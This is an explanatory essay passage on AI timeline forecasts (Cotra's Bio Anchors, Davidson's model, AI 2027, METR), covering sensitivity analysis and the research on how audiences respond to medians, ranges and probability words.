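Changing an input can also have effects that the reader didn't intend. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but that the easiest fifth need the same as before. In the playground, this means raising the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7. The model calculates the compute needed to automate the first 5% of tasks as

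requirement / gap^(9.5/7).

The compute needed to automate the easiest tasks falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, a factor of about 12, although the reader did not hold the view that these tasks need less. The model starts a surge of investment when AI can do 6% of tasks, and that surge now comes about two and a half years earlier. The link between the two sliders is in the code, so a reader could not learn of this effect from any label on them.

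### Single values and sensitivity analysis

Hobbhahn thought Cotra's growth rates should be distributions that can change over time, rather than single values. Fixed values can make the forecast too narrow without changing the median. In the worked example, growth of 3.6-fold a year gives a median wait of 15 years and an 80% interval of 5 to 26 years. If growth is equally likely to be 2.2-fold, 3.6-fold or 5.8-fold a year, the median is still about 15 years, but the interval widens to 5 to 33 years.

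Hobbhahn had the same problem in his own version of the model, which kept single values. He adjusted for it by hand in a separate set of personal estimates, which put the 10th percentile at about 2028, the median at 2041 and the 75th percentile at 2058. The gap between the 10th and 75th percentiles grew only from 27 years to 30, so the adjustment mostly moved the dates later.

A sensitivity analysis would have shown readers how much depended on the growth rates. The forecaster changes one input at a time across a plausible range and records the results. For the worked example with growth of 3.6-fold a year, where the median wait is 15 years and the chance within five years is 10%, it looks like this:

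| Input changed | Range tried | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the distribution | 10^32 to 10^38 FLOP | 11 to 20 years | 20% to 4% |
| Standard deviation | 4 to 6 OOMs | 15 to 16 years | 7% to 11% |
| Growth in effective compute | 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold a year | 21 to 8 years | 6% to 24% |
| Leftover probability | 0% to 25% | 15 to 19 years | 10% to 7% |

Growth has the largest effect on both results, so a forecaster could use this table to see that it deserves more time. But the ranking depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Replacing Cotra's 30% a year for algorithmic progress with the 68% from her main source cuts the worked example's median wait from 15 years to between 12 and 13, while the threefold gain that Epoch AI later estimated cuts it to 9. An analysis limited to the figures available to Cotra would have shown that algorithmic progress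 was important but missed most of the error.

The same method can show that an input has too little effect. One reader of an earlier timelines model found that changing the length of tasks that AI systems can currently complete hardly changed the forecast date, although the model was supposed to extrapolate from that length. An assumption about accelerating growth had already determined much of the result.

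Changing one input while the rest stay at their best guesses can also miss combinations of inputs. METR's 2026 model avoids this by drawing the other inputs at random from their ranges each time. The two inputs that delay the automation of AI research the most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly automation rises with effective compute. METR also names the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of its two main uncertainties. Kokotajlo found much the same question in Cotra's spreadsheet.

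## Medians, ranges and words: summarising a wide forecast and how audiences respond

Most people who hear about a forecast never open its spreadsheet. They get a sentence or two from an article or a friend, so someone has to choose what to include. The table shows four ways to summarise the worked example, all assuming 2020 algorithms.

| Summary | Sentence | What the reader can't recover |
|---|---|---|
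| Median | "The requirement is as likely to be above 10^35 FLOP as below it." | How wide the distribution is |
| 80% interval | "There is an 80% chance that it lies between 10^28.6 and 10^41.4 FLOP." | How the probability is spread within the range |
| Threshold probabilities | "There is a 16% chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough, 50% for 10^35 and 84% for 10^40." | How far the tails extend |
| Words | "It will probably take far more compute than anyone has used so far." | Every number |

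None of these uses the mean or the peak, because each has two values dozens of OOMs apart.

The median is the easiest summary to remember, but it doesn't show how wide the distribution is. If the standard deviation were one order of magnitude instead of five, the median would still be 10^35 FLOP, but the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough would fall from 16% to about three in ten million.

The interval gives the forecast's width but not how probability is spread within it, which readers imagine in very different ways. Rounding the interval to "between 10^29 and 10^41" makes it easier to say but slightly changes the probability it contains, to 77%.

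Threshold probabilities take longer to state, but anyone with a budget in mind can use them directly. A reader who knows that the distribution is a bell curve can also reconstruct all of it from these probabilities. In a bell curve, 16% of the probability lies below the point one standard deviation under the mean, and 84% lies below the point one standard deviation over it. The mean is therefore halfway between 30 and 40, at 35, and the standard deviation is half the distance between them, or 5.

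The three figures also work best when there is some chance that no amount of compute would be enough. If that chance is 10%, they become 14%, 45% and 76%, and the forecaster can add the 10% at the end of the sentence. The 80% interval would lose its upper end, and the median would shift with no indication of why.

### What people quoted from Cotra's report

Cotra worried about short versions of her forecast from the start. When she shared a draft in July 2020, she asked people not to "share it widely in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. The report was unfinished, she expected to revise it, and it did not represent Open Philanthropy's view.

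People still shortened the forecast despite the request, and they mostly repeated the date. Six years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes her headline prediction as "centered around the 2050s" and later gives the median as 2053 instead of 2052. It also gives the forecast event as artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of transformative AI, and the number of anchors as five instead of six. Alexander knows the report well and was writing for readers who wanted the details, so less careful summaries probably differ more from the original.

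These changes are small compared with leaving out the range. Alexander does mention that her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival as early as many people now expect, but someone who has heard only "the 2050s" can't tell whether the forecast probability of arrival before 2030 was 8% or 0.1%. People also share messages about scientific findings less often on social media when the messages express more uncertainty, so a version without the range is more likely to be shared.

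Asking people not to share a chart doesn't give them an alternative to share. Cotra could have provided one by writing a short summary that included the early probability, such as "about an 8% chance before 2030 and 47% before 2050". People could have copied that as easily as "around 2050".

### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The forecasters explained that, at publication, 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's was later still.

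The most likely year can come long before the median. In the version of the worked example where growth in effective compute slows sharply after five years, the most likely year is the fifth, with a probability of about 7%. No later year has more than about 2.5%, but together the later years have enough probability to make the median wait 16 years. A scenario has to be set in a particular year, and the fifth would be a reasonable choice, but a reader who mistook it for the median would be more than a decade too early.

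By November 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new model, The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project responded that recent articles had misreported its views. Anyone who compared "2027" with "2030" would see a three-year delay, but they would be comparing a mode with a median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two years.

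Revisions can reduce trust in a forecaster even when they are reported accurately. Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015), in *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, found that people trusted an expert who replaced an interval with a narrower one more than an expert who replaced it with a wider one. This gives forecasters a bad incentive, because they should widen an interval when they discover a new source of error. Publishing the old and new medians for the same event, with the reason for the change, would at least prevent readers from thinking a forecaster had changed their view when the report had only switched to a different statistic.

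### A median that applies only if AGI arrives

A median date can also depend on a condition that is easy to leave out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 results, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but both dates assumed that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It would therefore be wrong to summarise the result as "Experts expect AGI by 2050".

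The overall median is the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%, which happens when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The two published figures don't determine that year, but it would be about 2062 if the conditional probability after 2050 were spread evenly over the rest of the century. It would be earlier if, as seems likely, more of that probability fell soon after 2050.

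A forecaster who has to choose one sentence should give the unconditional probability: "about a 40% chance by 2050".

### Words for probabilities

Many people would rather write "likely" than "84%". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tries to make such words precise by giving each a range of probabilities. Juanchich (2020) lists these ranges. Some of them appear below, with the corresponding amounts of compute in the worked example.

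| IPCC term | Probability | Amounts of compute that would have this chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Below 10^28.6 FLOP |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Below 10^32.8 FLOP |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 10^32.8 to 10^37.1 FLOP |
| Likely | 66–100% | Above 10^37.1 FLOP |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Above 10^41.4 FLOP |

The terms are coarse even when readers know the definitions. "Unlikely" correctly describes both the chance that 10^24 FLOP would be enough, which is about 1%, and the chance that 10^32 FLOP would be, which is 27%.

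Most readers don't know the definitions. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested the terms on 25 samples of people from 24 countries, covering 17 languages. People read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the writers meant. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". When the numerical range appeared next to the word in the sentence, their estimates moved closer to the definitions and they distinguished the terms better. This pattern held across all the samples.

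On this evidence, a forecaster who uses a word should print the number with it, but whether to keep the word is less clear. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words communicate an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while the reverse is true of numbers. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviewed earlier research and similarly concluded that people learn more from a phrase such as "unlikely" than just how strongly the speaker expects something.

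Phrases with the same numerical meaning can imply different recommendations. "It is unlikely that 10^30 FLOP would be enough" and "there is a small chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough" both fit a probability of 16%. Juanchich cites research in which negative terms such as "unlikely" suggested that people should not act, and reduced trust. According to *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people also judge such terms to be less based on evidence than positive ones. "A small chance (16%)" is therefore better if the forecaster wants readers to take the early tail seriously, but "a 16% chance" is closer to neutral.

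Collins and Mandel found that when a forecaster had given an event a low probability, using a number made the forecaster more credible if the event happened, while using words did so if it didn't. For high-probability events, the format made no difference. The results only partly confirm earlier research, which suggested that numbers make forecasters more credible. Someone who gives the early arrival of transformative AI a low probability therefore gains most from using a number if it does arrive early.

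### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters often leave out the range because they think including it will make them look uninformed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant.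 The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the report's writers, while the range did not.

Van der Bles and colleagues combined the four experiments and found that ranges reduced trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a news article that gave the unemployment rate in one of three ways. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

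These were all figures about the present or the past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested a forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told some of 2,309 people in the UK that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, with or without a range from 371 to 1,081. Adding the range did not significantly change people's trust in the number or its source. A larger study by the same team, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, found that adding a range to a number about the present slightly reduced trust in the number but did not significantly reduce trust in its source.

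Research on advice has found similar results. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were usually more willing to follow a numerical estimate when it came with a confidence interval.

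### Evidence that people prefer narrow ranges

Other experiments are less encouraging. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, had 180 people in Oregon read fictional news stories about a chemical in drinking water. Some stories gave a single estimate of the cancer risk. Others added that the true risk could be anything from zero to ten times the estimate. Of the 56 people who saw a range and correctly reported seeing one, 66% agreed that discussing it made the government agency seem more honest. But 34% agreed that it made the agency seem less competent, and one member of a later focus group called the agency "honest imbeciles".

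The split between honesty and competence isn't very consistent across studies. In another of Johnson and Slovic's experiments, with 217 people and a fuller explanation of the uncertainty, the range had no significant effect on either judgment. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, describes a follow-up in which as many people disagreed as agreed that the range made the agency seem honest. In a later analysis, 25% to 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as the opposite.

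Wide ranges cause more trouble when people compare two forecasts. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, ran five experiments in which 923 people saw predictions from different teams of scientists, such as warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C from one team and 2.2 to 5.4°C from another. In the experiments that allowed a middle or neutral answer, 45% of people treated the narrower prediction as more certain and 26% the wider one. The answers depended partly on the question, but even when people were asked which prediction was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wider one, although it covers every outcome that the narrower one covers. In one experiment, people also thought the narrower range showed more expertise.

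Løhre and colleagues cite an even stronger result by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster (1995), who found that people sometimes prefer a narrow range that misses the correct answer to a wide one that contains it. This can be sensible, because a range that just misses may be more useful than one so wide that it rules out almost nothing. But it also tempts forecasters to give too narrow a range. "Between 10^34 and 10^36 FLOP" will sound more expert than "between 10^28.6 and 10^41.4", but in the worked example it has only a 16% chance of being right, compared with 80% for the wider range.

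### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies presented the ranges. Van der Bles and colleagues showed each person one figure. In their second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not change how uncertain people thought the number was, probably because they had no other range to compare it with. Løhre and colleagues showed wide and narrow ranges side by side. A reader who sees a single compute forecast may therefore accept a wide interval, but prefer a rival's narrower one on seeing the two together.

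The ranges in the trust experiments were also far narrower than those for required compute. In the first unemployment example, the top of the range was 10% above the bottom. The widest range went from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of nearly 13, while the worked example's 80% interval covers a factor of more than six trillion. Nobody knows whether people would still trust a forecaster who gave them a range that wide.

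Adding that widest range to a central estimate did not significantly reduce trust, but giving the range on its own did. This is another reason to give a compute interval together with its median.

Rude (2023) suggests that the findings may conflict because people respond differently depending on what kind of uncertainty they think they are seeing. People don't blame a forecaster for the randomness of a coin toss, but they may blame an expert for not knowing a fact. Required compute looks more like an unknown fact, so people may blame the forecaster for being uncertain about it. Explaining why nobody can know it yet might help. In the fuller version of Johnson and Slovic's story, people who agreed that good science typically has a range of uncertainty were less likely to think the agency incompetent. But people who already respected the agency may have been more willing to accept that statement.

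Finally, people seem to accept uncertainty more easily when it has limits. Stanford News (2019) describes an experiment in which Lauren Howe and colleagues showed predictions of sea-level rise to a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. They reported that giving the best and worst cases along with the most likely outcome increased trust in the scientists. The benefit disappeared when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. A leftover probability and a note of doubt about the model are caveats of this kind. Forecasters should still include them, but can't expect them to increase trust as a range with a best and worst case does.

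People accept a wide interval more easily when its probability is stated. Løhre and colleagues report a later study in which most people considered a wide interval with a 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with 50%. They also suggest giving both a narrow and a wide interval. For the worked example, these would be a 50% chance of 10^31.6 to 10^38.4 FLOP and an 80% chance of 10^28.6 to 10^41.4. But four unfamiliar exponents are hard to take in from one sentence, and the three threshold probabilities give much the same information in round numbers.

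### "Nobody knows anything"

Members of Johnson and Slovic's focus groups reacted differently to the same range, a risk between zero and one in a hundred. One said, "I could have probably guessed that." Another pointed out that people who would rather not worry could find "plenty of support for not worrying about it". A forecast that spans 13 orders of magnitude could draw both reactions.

The first is mistaken because even a very wide distribution makes some outcomes unlikely. Someone who knows only that the requirement is between 10^20 and 10^60 FLOP, and considers every exponent equally likely, would give a 37.5% chance to requirements above 10^45 FLOP. In the worked example, that chance is 2.3%. The difference matters to anyone planning for this century, because it reduces the chance that the compute will stay out of reach from substantial to small.

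The range also looks less extreme when converted to dates. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the 80% interval of 13 OOMs becomes a wait of 5 to 26 years. People plan their pensions and their children's education with about that much uncertainty. A forecaster who expects to hear "so you have no idea" can give the dates and the assumed growth rate in the same sentence as the FLOP.

### "So there is nothing to do"

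Alexander calls the second reaction the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the inference that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. He introduced the name in 2023 in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he applies it to people who noticed that Cotra's model was imperfect and concluded that they could go on expecting nothing unusual. But her forecast could have been wrong in either direction, and her dates now look too late. Someone who ignored her report because it was so uncertain, and assumed that transformative AI was at least a century away, replaced a forecast that was probably off by about twenty years with one that looks much worse.

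Alexander is right that uncertainty about when something will happen does not mean it will happen late. "Business as usual for fifty years" is also a forecast and needs evidence like any other. But people can have better reasons for discounting a compute distribution.

The early tail may reflect the forecaster's ignorance more than any evidence about AI. In the worked example, the chance that 10^27 FLOP would be enough is 5.5%. A more confident forecaster who chose a standard deviation of 4 OOMs would put it at 2.3%, while a less confident one who chose 6 would put it at 9.1%. Knowing less therefore makes transformative AI seem more likely to need little compute and arrive soon. A sceptic can reasonably object to being asked to act on a probability that quadruples when the forecaster becomes less sure.

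The sceptic can also point to how far Cotra and the AI Futures forecasters have moved their own dates. People who expect the next forecast to be quite different may prefer to wait for it before doing anything expensive.

The strongest reason, though, is that even someone who accepts the 5.5% still has to know which action would help. Governments could regulate too early and lock in bad rules, or spend money preparing for a kind of AI that nobody ends up building. Cowen made the related argument that nobody could have foreseen the effects of earlier technologies such as the printing press. If people can't tell whether a precaution makes things better or worse, a higher probability of transformative AI is not a reason to take it.

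The first two objections are weaker than they seem, because a decision rarely needs an exact probability. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance that 10^27 FLOP would be enough is above 2%. All three standard deviations then lead to the same decision, so arguing over them is a waste of time. If the precaution is worth taking only above 5%, the decision depends on a number that nobody can measure, and the sceptic is right that the distribution doesn't settle it. Waiting for a better forecast also has a downside, which is greatest if the early dates turn out to be correct.

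The objection about which action would help is harder to answer, because it requires evidence about the precaution itself, which a better chart or sentence would not provide. Some precautions are easier to defend because they would be useful whether AI comes early or late and are easy to reverse. One example is paying researchers to measure what AI systems can do.

Giving people a date may also not make them want to do more. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that transformative AI would arrive in either 2026, 2030 or 2060, and compared them with people who saw no date. Seeing a date made people somewhat more worried about losing jobs to AI, but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. Each person saw a single date, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a probability distribution, or whether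 a wide one makes them more complacent than a narrow one.
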